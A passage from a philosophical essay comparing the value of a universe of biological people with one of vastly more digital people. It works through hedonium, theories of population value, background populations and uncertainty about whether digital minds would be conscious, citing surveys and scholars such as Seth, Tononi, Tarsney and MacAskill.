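If a is less than 1, welfare grows more slowly than resource use, and the smallest minds produce the largest total. With a = 0.5, a mind that uses a ten-thousandth of the resources has a hundredth of the welfare, so the same resources produce 100 times as much welfare. If a is greater than 1, a few giant minds produce the largest total. With a = 1.5, a mind that uses 10,000 times the resources has a million times the welfare, so the same resources also produce 100 times as much. Human-sized minds would produce the most welfare only if something special happened at about our size. Shulman and Bostrom think that would be a suspicious coincidence, unless welfare is by definition tied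 to human experience.

A mind must have some minimum size to feel anything, but nobody knows what it is. If it were just below human size, digital minds would have to be about as large as ours to feel anything, but most animals would feel nothing. Even then, copying the layout of a human brain would probably be wasteful, because much of the cortex processes detailed vision, and blind people are no less conscious than anyone else.

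### Hedonium

For a hedonist, all these improvements lead towards hedonium, Shulman's pleasure-maximising hardware. According to *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, even computing hardware built for other tasks would be "orders of magnitude less important" than hedonium. That includes the hardware running our happy digital people, because they use most of their computation for seeing, talking, planning and remembering, and only some of it for being happy.

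The reasoning doesn't require the best hardware to be made of silicon. Suppose biologists grew a kind of nerve tissue that produced 100 times as much pleasure per joule as the digital people do. A universe full of it would contain 10¹⁷ units of welfare, so the optimum would now be biological. On a scale where this universe scores 1, the biological people's universe scores 0.00001, and the happy digital people's universe scores 0.01, which makes it nearly worthless by comparison.

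Someone who isn't a hedonist will think a different kind of mind is the best use of resources, perhaps one with an enormous number of satisfied preferences. Ordinary human-like people, digital or biological, are unlikely to be the best use on that view either. They might be the best use on an objective list theory that gives great weight to distinctively human goods such as raising children.

Replication futility, the view that duplicates add no value, would weaken the case for hedonium much more than the case for digital people. The most efficient hedonium would presumably be one small circuit repeated everywhere, which on this view is worth no more than a single circuit. Kent similarly worries that an artificial intelligence trying to fit as many human lives as possible into the available space and time might find the life that is easiest to simulate and run it everywhere.

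### Whether pain is cheaper than pleasure

The same technology could also produce pain. Shulman calls hardware that produces the most pain per unit of energy "dolorium". Suppose a civilisation spends 6% of its energy on hedonium and 5% on dolorium. If both are equally efficient, pleasure exceeds pain. If a joule spent on dolorium produces twice as much pain as a joule spent on hedonium produces pleasure, pain exceeds pleasure by a ratio of 10 to 6.

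Shulman expects pleasure and pain to be equally efficient to produce, because both involve memory, decision-making and conscious reflection and so should make similar demands on hardware. Our worst pains may be stronger than our greatest pleasures, but he attributes this to evolution, which designers of artificial minds can ignore. A commenter on his essay objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful states might be easier to produce. Shulman answered that evolution linked pain to bodily damage, but an artificial mind needn't have this link.

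In a reply to the essay, Knutsson (2017) argues that we can't assess Shulman's claim until we know what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He compares it to asking whether a joule can produce more fear or more pride. Engineers couldn't begin to answer that until someone explained how much fear equals a given amount of pride. One proposal is to define a unit as the smallest difference that the subject can notice. Hardware might then produce a huge number of tiny noticeable differences without suffering especially badly, and Knutsson thinks some of us would feel that this was cheating.

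He also points out that the most efficient hardware needn't feel anything intense, because it maximises total pleasure, which might consist of a vast amount of mild contentment. Even if hedonium and dolorium were equally efficient once running, one might be cheaper to design and build.

Shulman cites people's choices and the number of neurons involved as evidence for his symmetry. Knutsson replies that we can't compare the neurons needed for equal amounts of pleasure and pain unless we already know which amounts are equal. This seems right, so the symmetry remains a reasonable first guess with little evidence for or against it.

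Knutsson's objection is weaker when applied to the comparison between biological and digital people. If an uploaded woman has the same experiences as she would have had in her body, her two possible lives are equally good whatever the unit of pleasure is. On the total view, a thousand lives as good as hers are then worth a thousand times as much as one, and we don't need to measure her happiness to reach that conclusion. We do need to measure it to say that a universe of lives like hers is nearly worthless compared with one full of hedonium, because hedonium contains no lives like hers.

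## How theories of value rank the two universes

The ratio of 0.001 between the value of the biological universe and that of the digital one depends on the second of the four claims, that the value of a population is the sum of the welfare in it. Many philosophers reject this claim for reasons unrelated to computers. The table applies the main alternatives to the running example of 10¹⁰ biological people or 10¹³ digital people, all at welfare 100. N is the number of people and K is 10¹⁰.

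| View | Value of a population | Biological | Digital | Biological ÷ digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Sum of welfare | 10¹² | 10¹⁵ | 0.001 |
| Average | Average welfare | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Critical level of 20 | Sum of (welfare − 20) | 8 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.001 |
| Critical level of 120 | Sum of (welfare − 120) | −2 × 10¹¹ | −2 × 10¹⁴ | Both bad, digital 1,000 times worse |
| Variable value | Average welfare × N/(N + K) | 50 | 99.9 | 0.5 |
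| Bounded | N/(N + K) | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.5 |

None of these formulas mentions substrate, so someone can give digital and biological people equal weight and still arrive at any of these results.

### Views that add up lives

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, name Bentham and Sidgwick among the apparent supporters of the total view, and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer among its recent defenders. One of Parfit's examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leads many people towards this view. A woman has an illness that would give any child she conceived now a permanent disability. If she waits a few months, she will have a different, healthy child. Most people think she should wait, although waiting does nothing for the child she would otherwise have had. A simple explanation is that we should want as much welfare as possible,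 whoever has it. But the average view explains the case equally well, because she has one child either way.

The main drawback of the total view is that it implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. However large and happy a population is, some much larger one with lives barely worth living would be better. For example, two trillion people at welfare 1 would be better than ten billion at 100. Parfit illustrated the conclusion with a vast population that has nothing but muzak and potatoes. He found it unacceptable, but *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) lists Hare, Tännsjö and Huemer among the philosophers who suggest that we may accept it.

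Anyone who prefers the digital universe only because its total welfare is larger must also prefer a universe of much worse lives if its total is larger still. Suppose a third kind of mind has a welfare of only 1 but uses a thousandth of the resources that a digital person does. The same resources would support 10¹⁶ of these minds, with ten times the total welfare of the digital universe. A total utilitarian would have to prefer this population, with its dreary lives, to ten trillion people with excellent lives.

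Parfit hoped to avoid such conclusions by denying that any quantity of lesser goods can make up for losing the best things in life. As lives get worse, people might lose Mozart's music first, then Haydn's, then Venice. His view would favour happy digital people over the dreary minds, but it wouldn't favour biological people over digital ones, because digital people can listen to Mozart too.

On critical-level views, an additional life improves the world only if its welfare is above a fixed level. The economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson have defended such a view, which subtracts this level from each person's welfare before adding up. With a critical level of 20, two trillion people at welfare 1 make the world much worse, so this repugnant conclusion no longer follows. Each person in our two universes contributes 80 instead of 100, and the ratio stays at 0.001. With a critical level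 of 120, even a life at welfare 100 makes the world worse. An empty universe would then be better than either, and the digital universe would be the worst of the three because it has the most people. Kavka proposed a milder version in which lives below the critical level are neutral, which would give both universes a value of zero.

These views have their own unpleasant implication, the sadistic conclusion, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius identified. They imply that adding people whose lives are worse than nothing can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. With a critical level of 20, adding 100 people at welfare 10 lowers the value of the world by 1,000, whereas adding one person in torment at −900 lowers it by only 920.

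Prioritarians, including Parfit, give more weight to a gain in welfare when it goes to somebody badly off. This doesn't change the ratio either, since everyone in both universes has the same welfare. Any view that values each life only by its welfare, and then adds up those values, makes the digital universe a thousand times as good or as bad as the biological one, unless such lives have zero value. Rejecting the total view is therefore not enough to avoid this result. Avoiding it by changing how welfare adds up requires denying that lives contribute to the value of the world independently of one another.

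### Averages and diminishing value

The average view, which Harsanyi and Hardin defended, ranks universes by average welfare, so the number of people doesn't matter in itself. On this view, two trillion people at welfare 1 are much worse than ten billion at 100, so the repugnant conclusion doesn't follow. Our two universes are equally good, but a universe with only one person, at welfare 101, would be better than either. The view also has the awful implication that a world with only one person, who is constantly tortured, is worse than a world with millions of people whose torture is very slightly milder. For these reasons, few philosophers accept it.

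Hurka proposed a compromise, the variable-value view, in 1983, and Ng later gave it a fully specified form. On such views, an additional good life adds a lot of value when there are few people and very little when there are many. Noah would therefore have had a much stronger reason to have children after the Flood than anyone has today. The formula in the table multiplies average welfare by N/(N + K). This fraction grows almost in proportion to the population, N, when N is small, and levels off near 1 when N is large. There are exactly K biological people, so their value is half the limit for people at welfare 100, and a thousand times as many digital people can at most double it.

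This compromise also leads to the sadistic conclusion. Bossert and colleagues prove that, within a very broad family of views that includes Hurka's, every view that avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic one. Their proof needs one mild assumption, roughly that inequalities within a fixed group stop mattering once enough other people exist. Budolfson and Spears (2022) report more generally, in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, that avoiding the repugnant conclusion requires rejecting at least one highly plausible principle. If every view has an unappealing implication, the repugnant conclusion is weaker evidence against adding up welfare than it first appears.

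Bounded views put a ceiling on value, however many happy people there are. In the table the ceiling is 1, and for people at other levels of welfare, N can stand for their total welfare divided by 100. The main attraction of bounded views is that they rule out the reckless gambles that the total view leads to when options are ranked by expected total value. If the biological universe already has half of the greatest possible value, a gamble between extinction and something better needs at least a 50% chance of success to be as good.

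The ratio of 0.5 depends on K, the number of happy people needed to reach half the maximum value. If K were 10¹³, the ratio would fall to 0.002, and if it were 10⁷, it would rise to 0.999. A happy planet of ten billion people is nearly as good as anything could be only if K is small. But even with K at ten billion, that one planet is half as good as 10²² stars with ten billion happy people around each. Most people who think that each of those distant people matters will find this hard to accept.

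### Everyone else in the universe

So far we have ranked the two universes as if nobody else ever existed. But any future population joins all the people and animals that have already lived, and perhaps others too far away for us to affect. This background population can change the ranking on the average view, though not on views that add up lives.

Suppose the background contains M beings with an average welfare of c, and we add n people at welfare w. The average for everyone rises by

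n(w − c)/(n + M).

If M is much larger than n, adding more people hardly changes the denominator, so the rise is almost proportional to n(w − c). A critical-level view with a critical level of c ranks the additions by this same quantity. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the average view and variable-value views converge on this critical-level view as the background population grows.

If the background population is 10²⁰ beings at welfare 50, adding the ten billion biological people raises the average by 10¹⁰ × 50 ÷ 10²⁰, or 5 × 10⁻⁹. Adding the ten trillion digital people raises it by about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The ratio of the first increase to the second is 0.001, so an average utilitarian who was indifferent between the two universes without the background population agrees almost exactly with a total utilitarian when it is included.

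The background's average welfare cancels out of this ratio as long as it is below 100. If it were above 100, both universes would lower the average, the digital one by about a thousand times as much.

Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. They assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals were alive at any time over those 66 million years, and that a tenth of them died each year. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰. Weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for less than a human, still leaves the equivalent of about 10¹³ humans.

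These numbers are large compared with those in our example but tiny compared with the population of a civilisation that has filled the reachable universe. If each of 10²² stars supported ten billion biological people, the choice would be between 10³² biological people and 10³⁵ digital people.

| Background population | Size | Ratio for 10¹⁰ and 10¹³ people | Ratio for 10³² and 10³⁵ people |
|---|---|---|---|
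| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Past humans | 10¹¹ | 0.09 | 1 |
| Past mammals, weighted | 10¹³ | 0.002 | 1 |
| Past vertebrates | 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.001 | 1 |
| 100 alien civilisations of 10³⁵ | 10³⁷ | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the original comparison, the average view agrees with the total view only if the universe contains an enormous number of aliens. It could, because the whole universe appears to be at least 100 times as large as the part we could ever reach, so if civilisations are common, at least 99% of them are beyond our influence. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident about this than about their estimates for animals. Nobody knows whether such aliens exist, let alone whether they are happier than our digital people.

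Variable-value views may resemble the total view even without aliens. Spears and Stefánsson, in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, start from plausible assumptions about the number and welfare of people across all of time and add a very weak version of the principle that creating extra people with good lives doesn't make the world worse. Two leading variable-value views then become nearly identical to the total view and lead to conclusions that should repel anyone who rejected the total view only because of the repugnant conclusion.

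The average view has the same problem. Against a background of 10²⁰ beings at welfare 0, adding two trillion people at welfare 1 raises the average twice as much as adding ten billion people at welfare 100. Average utilitarians would also be easy to manipulate. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that we are average utilitarians and that the inhabitants of the Andromeda Galaxy are total utilitarians. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of small animals with bland lives and send us proof. We would then have to act almost like total utilitarians. If we had been indifferent between our two universes, we would now have to choose the digital one.

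An average utilitarian might answer that we should average only over beings whose lives our choices could still affect, which would make the two universes equal again. But two people who share this view can end up with an outcome that both consider worse than another they could have produced. Suppose Ann can create either one person at welfare 0, whose life will be over before Ben acts, or one person at −1 who will live during Ben's time. Ben will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben leaves that person out of his average and creates the one person at 6. If she creates the person at −1, Ben has to include that person, so he gets a higher average by creating the three people at 5. Ann creates the person at −1 because the average for her is then 3.5 rather than 3. Both of them would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people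 at 5.

### Whether bounded views are nearly linear

Forethought makes a similar argument about views that bound the value of the whole universe. On these views, total value rises with the number of happy lives along a curve that gradually flattens. The universe is probably so large that everything humanity could ever do would move us only a short distance along the curve, and a short enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. In practice, value would be nearly proportional to the resources we use well, so the biological universe would again be worth about a thousandth of the digital one.

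This works for the formula in the table. Suppose the background has as much welfare as B people at welfare 100. Adding n more people at that level increases the value of the universe by

nK/[(B + K)(B + K + n)].

A background of 10²⁰ beings at welfare 50 gives B = 5 × 10¹⁹. Adding ten billion people then gives almost the same denominator as adding ten trillion, and the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.001.

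However, the argument fails for some other bounded views. Suppose value is 1 − exp(−N/K) instead, which also rises from 0 towards 1. Adding n people now increases the value by

exp(−B/K) × (1 − exp(−n/K)).

The background appears only in the first factor, which is the same for both universes and cancels. The ratio is (1 − exp(−1)) ÷ (1 − exp(−1,000)), or about 0.63, whether the background is empty or contains 10²⁰ or 10⁵⁰ happy people.

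A piece of a curve is nearly straight if its slope hardly changes. On the first curve, the slope changes more gradually as the population grows, so it hardly changes over an addition that is small compared with the background population. On the exponential curve, the slope falls by 63% with every K people added, however many already exist, so the curve is nearly straight only over additions that are small compared with K. If K were 10³⁰, both populations would be small compared with it, and the ratio would be 0.001 after all.

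Sider's geometrism, a real theory of value described by Bossert and colleagues, behaves in the same way. It ranks people with positive welfare from best off to worst off, then gives the first person's welfare full weight, multiplies the second's by a number β slightly below 1, the third's by β², and so on. If β is 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, the ratio between our two universes is again about 0.63, whatever the background population. But geometrism favours the better off, which is a serious drawback. With β at 0.5, two people at welfare 60 and 40 are worth 80, whereas two people at 50 are worth only 75.

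Even with the first formula, the ratio moves away from 0.5 only if we are almost certain that the background is large. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the rest of the universe contains no welfare. If it contains none, the biological universe adds 0.5 and the digital one 0.999. If the background is large, both add less than 10⁻¹⁶. The expected values, 0.005 and 0.00999, therefore come almost entirely from the unlikely case, and their ratio is back to about 0.5. A background in which happiness and suffering cancel out would have the same effect as an empty one. This is plausible, since Tarsney and Thomas think the average welfare of wild animals is probably close to zero.

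Forethought's argument therefore shows that many bounded views could rank our universes much as the total view does if it is certain that there is a vast amount of happiness elsewhere, but not that bounded views in general do so.

### Bounding the difference humanity makes

Someone who considers aliens irrelevant might instead apply the bound only to the difference humanity makes. The ratio is then 0.5 whatever happens in other galaxies.

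Forethought objects that this can lead us to choose an option that is worse for the universe. Suppose that distant aliens have a total welfare of either 0 or 10, with equal probability. A safe project would add 5 units in either case, for a universe total of 5 or 15. A riskier project would add 15 units if the aliens have 0 and subtract 4 if they have 10, for a total of 15 or 6. The riskier project is better for the universe because it replaces an even chance of 5 with an even chance of 6. But if we value our own contribution d at d/(d + 5), the safe project scores 0.5, while the riskier one scores 0.75 half the time and less than zero otherwise, so we would choose the safe project because it makes our contribution more reliable.

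A second difficulty concerns suffering. We could add up the good lives and the bad lives separately, apply a bounded formula to each total, and subtract. Forethought supposes that a utopia around a single star achieves at least half of the greatest possible value, and that suffering counts as heavily as happiness. One star's worth of misery then achieves at least half of the greatest possible badness. A civilisation that filled 10²² stars and devoted just one of them to misery would therefore lose at least half of the value it could have achieved.

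This has a large effect on our two universes. Suppose that for every thousand happy people, a few others have lives worth −100. We apply N/(N + K) separately to the happy people and the miserable ones, keeping K at 10¹⁰.

| Miserable people per 1,000 happy people | Biological | Digital | Biological ÷ digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.490 | 0.090 | 5.5 |

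With one miserable person per thousand, the universes are equally good, and with ten, the biological universe is more than five times as good. The biological universe comes out ahead because it is smaller. A thousand times as many happy people add little once their value has levelled off, while the misery that comes with them is still accumulating. On the total view, the same proportions of misery would leave the biological universe a thousandth as good as the digital one.

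We could avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the formula, which keeps the ratio at about 0.5 in all three rows. But Forethought points out that tiny changes could then greatly affect a universe's value. A universe with a million galaxies of suffering and exactly enough galaxies of happiness to balance them would be worth no more than extinction. Adding one happy star would make it as good as a utopia around one star with no suffering anywhere, and it is hard to believe that a single star could make so much difference.

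### Variety

People who dislike the idea of a universe full of happy digital people may be imagining them as identical. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill from joint work with Tarsney, makes variety part of its theory of value. MacAskill imagines a moment of love or insight far more wonderful than any human has ever experienced, and a universe that endlessly repeats a very slightly better one. Nobody in that universe ever experiences the first moment, which seems a great loss. He also argues that most of us would rather have many kinds of wonderful experience than repeat the best one forever, even if we could never get bored.

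The theory arranges possible experiences so that similar ones are close together. Each happy experience adds welfare to its own region and the regions nearby, and the value of a region levels off as welfare there accumulates. In a toy version with nine regions, welfare of x in a region is worth x/(x + 1), which is always less than 1. A universe that repeats one excellent experience adds welfare to at most six regions, so its total value stays below 6, while the value of a varied universe can get arbitrarily close to 9.

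In a simplified version, lives fall into separate kinds, and n people living one kind of life are together worth n/(n + 1,000,000). The ten billion biological people live 10,000 kinds of life, with a million people to each kind, so their universe is worth 5,000.

| Kinds of digital life | People per kind | Value of the digital universe | Biological ÷ digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10¹² | 10 | 500 |
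| 10,000 | 10⁹ | 9,990 | 0.5 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁶ | 5,000,000 | 0.001 |

Variety gives the biological universe an advantage only if the digital people's experiences are monotonous. Designers could give digital people senses, emotions and friendships that no living body could support, so a varied digital population is at least as realistic as a monotonous one. Experiences also don't differ in kind just because some occur in brains made of cells. If an uploaded woman enjoys her garden exactly as she did before, her pleasure is the same kind of experience.

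In a reply to comments on the draft of *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that a future of joyful and diverse human-like lives could still miss most of the possible value if it left out stranger minds. That criticism applies as much to a universe of human-like digital people as to a biological one. The value of variety therefore counts against filling the universe with any single kind of mind. Each additional duplicate adds less value than the one before, but still adds some.

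The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that variety benefits nobody, since moving from a universe of identical, perfect lives to a varied one makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake faces the same objection. This is a fair reply to someone who already has such values, but it gives a utilitarian little reason to adopt them. The view also has a serious problem with suffering, acknowledged in the draft. If the total badness of similar suffering also levels off, adding a vast amount of torment and one barely good life to a universe that already contains enough torment could be better than adding nothing.

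### The survival of humanity or of biological life

Someone might instead value the survival of humanity, or of living things, for its own sake. The Saturation View draft notes that many people think this way about species and works of art. For example, they think it matters that Michelangelo's *David* exists at all, and that each further replica matters less. If the existence of biological people has a value like this, we can add a fixed bonus to the value of any universe that contains them. This is consistent with giving everyone equal weight because the bonus isn't part of anyone's welfare, so a biological person's headache still counts as much as a digital person's.

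In the running example, the bonus that makes the two universes equal is

10¹⁵ − 10¹² = 9.99 × 10¹⁴.

This bonus is 999 times the welfare of all ten billion biological people. If the efficiency gap were only 260, the bonus would have to be 259 times their welfare. It would be extraordinary, though possible, to believe that humanity's existence matters hundreds of times as much as the happiness of everyone alive. This belief would imply that we should let nearly everybody live in misery if that were the only way to prevent human extinction.

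A fixed bonus also can't restore equality at every scale. In the reachable universe, 10³² biological people have a total welfare of 10³⁴, and 10³⁵ digital people have 10³⁷. A bonus of 9.99 × 10¹⁴ would be far too small to close that gap. It would have to be nearly 10³⁷, about 10²⁵ times the welfare of ten billion happy people. If the bonus instead grew with the number of biological people, each additional biological person would add more to the value of the world than an equally happy digital person, so the two would no longer have the equal weight that the bonus was supposed to preserve.

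The effect of the bonus also depends on what is supposed to survive. If we value humanity for its history, languages and music, digital people who inherited these might carry them on. Both universes would then receive the bonus, so it would not narrow the gap in value between them. The bonus favours the biological universe only if it is for living bodies as such.

A civilisation could ensure the survival of biological humanity with a small share of its resources. Devoting 0.1% of them to biological people would support ten million people with a total welfare of 10⁹ units, while the digital population would lose 10¹² units. Giving the survival of biological humanity a bonus of about 10¹² units would justify this, and that is a thousandth of the bonus needed to make the two universes equally good. Someone who values this survival therefore has a good reason to reserve some resources for biological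 people, but needs a different reason to fill the universe with them when each needs a thousand times the resources of a digital person.

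## Deciding when consciousness and the right theory are uncertain

The comparison so far has assumed that the digital people are conscious, but nobody who had to choose between the two universes could be sure of that. Let p be the probability that they are conscious, and suppose that a universe of unconscious ones has no value. If the efficiency gap is G, the digital universe is worth G times as much as the biological one with probability p, and nothing otherwise. Its expected total is higher when

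p × G > 1, or p > 1/G.

In the running example, where the gap is 1,000, a 0.1% chance of consciousness is enough. This threshold equals the biological universe's relative value, because filling the universe with beings who may or may not be conscious is the kind of gamble used to define relative value.

| Efficiency gap | Threshold for p | Expected digital total ÷ biological total when p = 0.2% |
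|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0.01 |
| 260 | About 0.4% | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 26,000 | 0.004% | 52 |
| 10¹⁵ | One in 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹² |

Someone who thinks there is a 0.2% chance that the digital people are conscious should prefer the biological universe if the gap is 260 and the digital one if it is 1,000. With a gap of 10¹⁵, hardly any argument about consciousness could affect the choice. To prefer the biological universe, a person would have to be as sure that computers can't be conscious as that they won't win two lotteries in a row at odds of one in 30 million each. But that gap assumes that biological settlers waste almost all of their star's light. With a gap of 260, a person who is more than 99.6% sure that computers can't be conscious can reasonably choose the biological universe. The gap between a digital mind and a living brain in a tank is roughly 5, and at that size even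 moderate doubts about digital consciousness are decisive.

The gap and the probability also depend on each other. Suppose a detailed simulation of a brain has a 50% chance of being conscious and a gap of 260, while a cruder program has a 5% chance and a gap of 26,000. The detailed simulations then have an expected total 130 times the biological total, and the crude programs have one 1,300 times as large. Someone who maximises the expected total would choose the crude programs, even though they have a 95% chance of feeling nothing.

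### Why computers might not be conscious

Computational functionalism is the view that some kind of computation is sufficient for consciousness. If it is true, a computer running the right program is conscious, whatever it is made of. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts this in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* and defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

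Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that brains have no sharp division between software and hardware. Some neurons apparently fire to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so a silicon chip that did everything such a neuron does would need a metabolism too. If Seth is right, surgeons could never replace a man's neurons with perfect silicon substitutes, as Chalmers's thought experiment requires. A functionalist can answer that the chips only need to send the right signals to other neurons, and that the surgeons could dispose of the waste some other way. They would then disagree about which of a neuron's activities matter for experience.

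Seth's positive case starts from the brain's main job, keeping the body alive. The brain constantly predicts quantities such as heart rate and blood oxygen to control them, and Seth suggests that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels. The regulation extends down to the chemistry of each cell, and a program has no such chemistry to maintain.

He adds that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, so a simulated brain need not feel anything. But he accepts that a computer simulating a computation really carries it out. The comparison with rain therefore works only if consciousness isn't a computation, which is the point in dispute.

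*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* collects objections to Seth's view. Leonard Dung points out that Seth needs a feature that only living things can have and that consciousness requires. Matthias Michel objects that sponges, bacteria and yeast seem to regulate themselves in the way Seth describes, and that our bodies digest food and fight infections without any feeling. These objections are persuasive against the features Seth proposes, but consciousness might still require some other biological feature. Seth says that he has no conclusive argument, that he holds a minority view and that he hasn't ruled out artificial consciousness.

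The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a different reason for doubt. It holds that consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that the properties the theory relies on are neither computational nor distinctively biological. The theory's measure, Φ, is high when the parts influence each other so thoroughly that no division into separate pieces would capture what the whole does. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), even inactive elements, such as a neuron that isn't firing, affect Φ, so two systems can do exactly the same things and have different values of Φ.

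Ordinary computers score poorly on this measure. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a computer's modular design would probably split it into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to small networks of logic units and to a simple computer that simulates them exactly. They concluded that the computer could match what a network does without matching its experience. *Consciousness* (2014) likewise concludes that a computer faithfully simulating a human brain would experience "next to nothing".

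The theory doesn't require consciousness to be biological, however. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. *AI and Consciousness* notes that, on this theory, engineers could easily design AI systems with arbitrarily high degrees of consciousness. If the theory is right, a universe of uploaded people on ordinary computers would contain no conscious experience, while the same people on specially built hardware might be as happy as they seemed. Nobody knows how much energy that hardware would need, so the efficiency gap between digital and biological beings would have to be recalculated.

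*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses versions of the neuron-replacement argument against integrated information theory's verdict on computers. Suppose surgeons transferred the functions of a man's brain, region by region, to an ordinary computer. If the theory is right, he would eventually experience almost nothing, yet he would still describe the red uniforms at a basketball game as vividly as ever. The theory's defenders can accept this, since they deny that what a system does determines what it feels, but they then have to explain why his sincere descriptions are such weak evidence of his experience.

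Another argument for functionalism is that there is no good alternative explanation of what makes brains special. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey said that the brain seems special because of how it works, and that there is no evidence that consciousness requires biology. Some thought an artificial process could play evolution's role in producing minds, because AI systems also develop under pressure to succeed in complex environments.

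Functionalism is less popular among philosophers than these debates suggest. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* reports that only about a third of respondents to a large 2020 survey of philosophers accepted it. It adds that computers could be conscious even if functionalism is false, because some theories that are neither functionalist nor biological allow for it. Doubts about functionalism therefore lower p, but not to zero. Someone who gives functionalism only a 10% chance, and thinks the digital people would be conscious if it is true, still has a p far above the threshold for a gap of 260.

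Researchers disagree sharply, particularly about whether today's AI systems are conscious. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) argue that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) doubts both the claim that AI is obviously not conscious and the claim that it probably already is. Evidence about chatbots has limited bearing on the two universes, since a simulation of a woman's brain would have much more in common with her than a chatbot does.

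### What specialists expect

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad asked all participants to consider only digital minds with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human.

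The median probability that such minds are possible in principle was 90%, and the most common answer was 100%. The median probability that somebody will ever create one was 73%, and only eight of the 66 people who answered gave a probability below 50%. The median probabilities that one would be created by particular dates were lower.

| Created by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
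| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The median answer for 2040 was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the academics and 15% among the forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, so their median is weak evidence, but it supports Caviola and Saad's warning that people who already take digital minds seriously were probably overrepresented.

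None of these figures is exactly p. A digital mind may be possible in principle even if the design a civilisation copies across the galaxies feels nothing. The estimates by date also account for the chance that a catastrophe or a ban prevents anyone from creating digital minds, which is irrelevant once we suppose the digital universe exists.

Other surveys asked different questions. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults, whose median estimates of the chance that AI will have subjective experience by 2034 were 25–30%. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes a 2026 survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, mainly about consciousness in infants, which also asked which groups have some conscious members. Current AI systems were selected by 6% of respondents and future ones by 39%. The question had no option for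 people who were unsure, so somebody who thought there was a 30% chance of conscious AI might well have left the box empty. The respondents may therefore be less sceptical than they seem when these figures are compared with a median of 90%.

Even the lowest estimate for future systems is far above 0.4%. If p is 15% and the gap is 260, the digital universe's expected total is 39 times the biological one's. For most of these specialists, then, doubts about consciousness reduce the digital universe's advantage but don't reverse it.

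Uncertainty about whether digital people would be happy could make the digital universe the worse choice. Caviola and Saad's respondents disagreed about whether the overall welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative, though they leaned slightly towards positive. Suppose the digital people have a 90% chance of being conscious and, if they are, a 60% chance of all having welfare of 100 and a 40% chance of all having −100. Their expected welfare is then 0.9 × (60 − 40) = 18 each, and with an efficiency gap of 1,000 the digital universe's expected total is 180 times the biological one. If the 60% and 40% are swapped, the expected total is just as far below zero, and a larger efficiency gap would make the digital universe worse.

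The choice may also include minds that are neither digital nor biological. Vinding argues against confidence that most future minds will be digital, partly by citing the philosopher David Pearce, who thinks the separate bits of a digital computer can't combine into a unified experience and could at most be tiny, disconnected specks of experience. Vinding's other reason, which applies even if digital minds are possible, is that they are only one of many kinds of artificial mind, some of which may run on machines that nobody has invented yet.

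Vinding is equally doubtful that traditional animals and humans will predominate, since engineers could probably reproduce whatever physical process produces feeling in something artificial. We can't infer from this forecast whether the digital or the biological universe would be better.

### An empty universe

A p of 10% is the probability that the digital people would be conscious, not the share of them who would be. If each person had an independent 10% chance of being conscious, about a trillion of the ten trillion would be conscious, give or take a few million. Their total welfare would be about 10¹⁴, a hundred times the biological total, and the digital universe would be a safe choice.

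But if Seth is right about life, or Tononi about ordinary computers, every digital person lacks consciousness for the same reason. The total therefore has a 10% chance of being 10¹⁵ and a 90% chance of being zero. The expected total is still 10¹⁴, so someone who cares only about expected totals sees no difference between the two cases, though most people would see an enormous one. Insurers can rely on averages because houses mostly burn down independently of each other, whereas here the outcome for a whole civilisation depends on one fact about consciousness.

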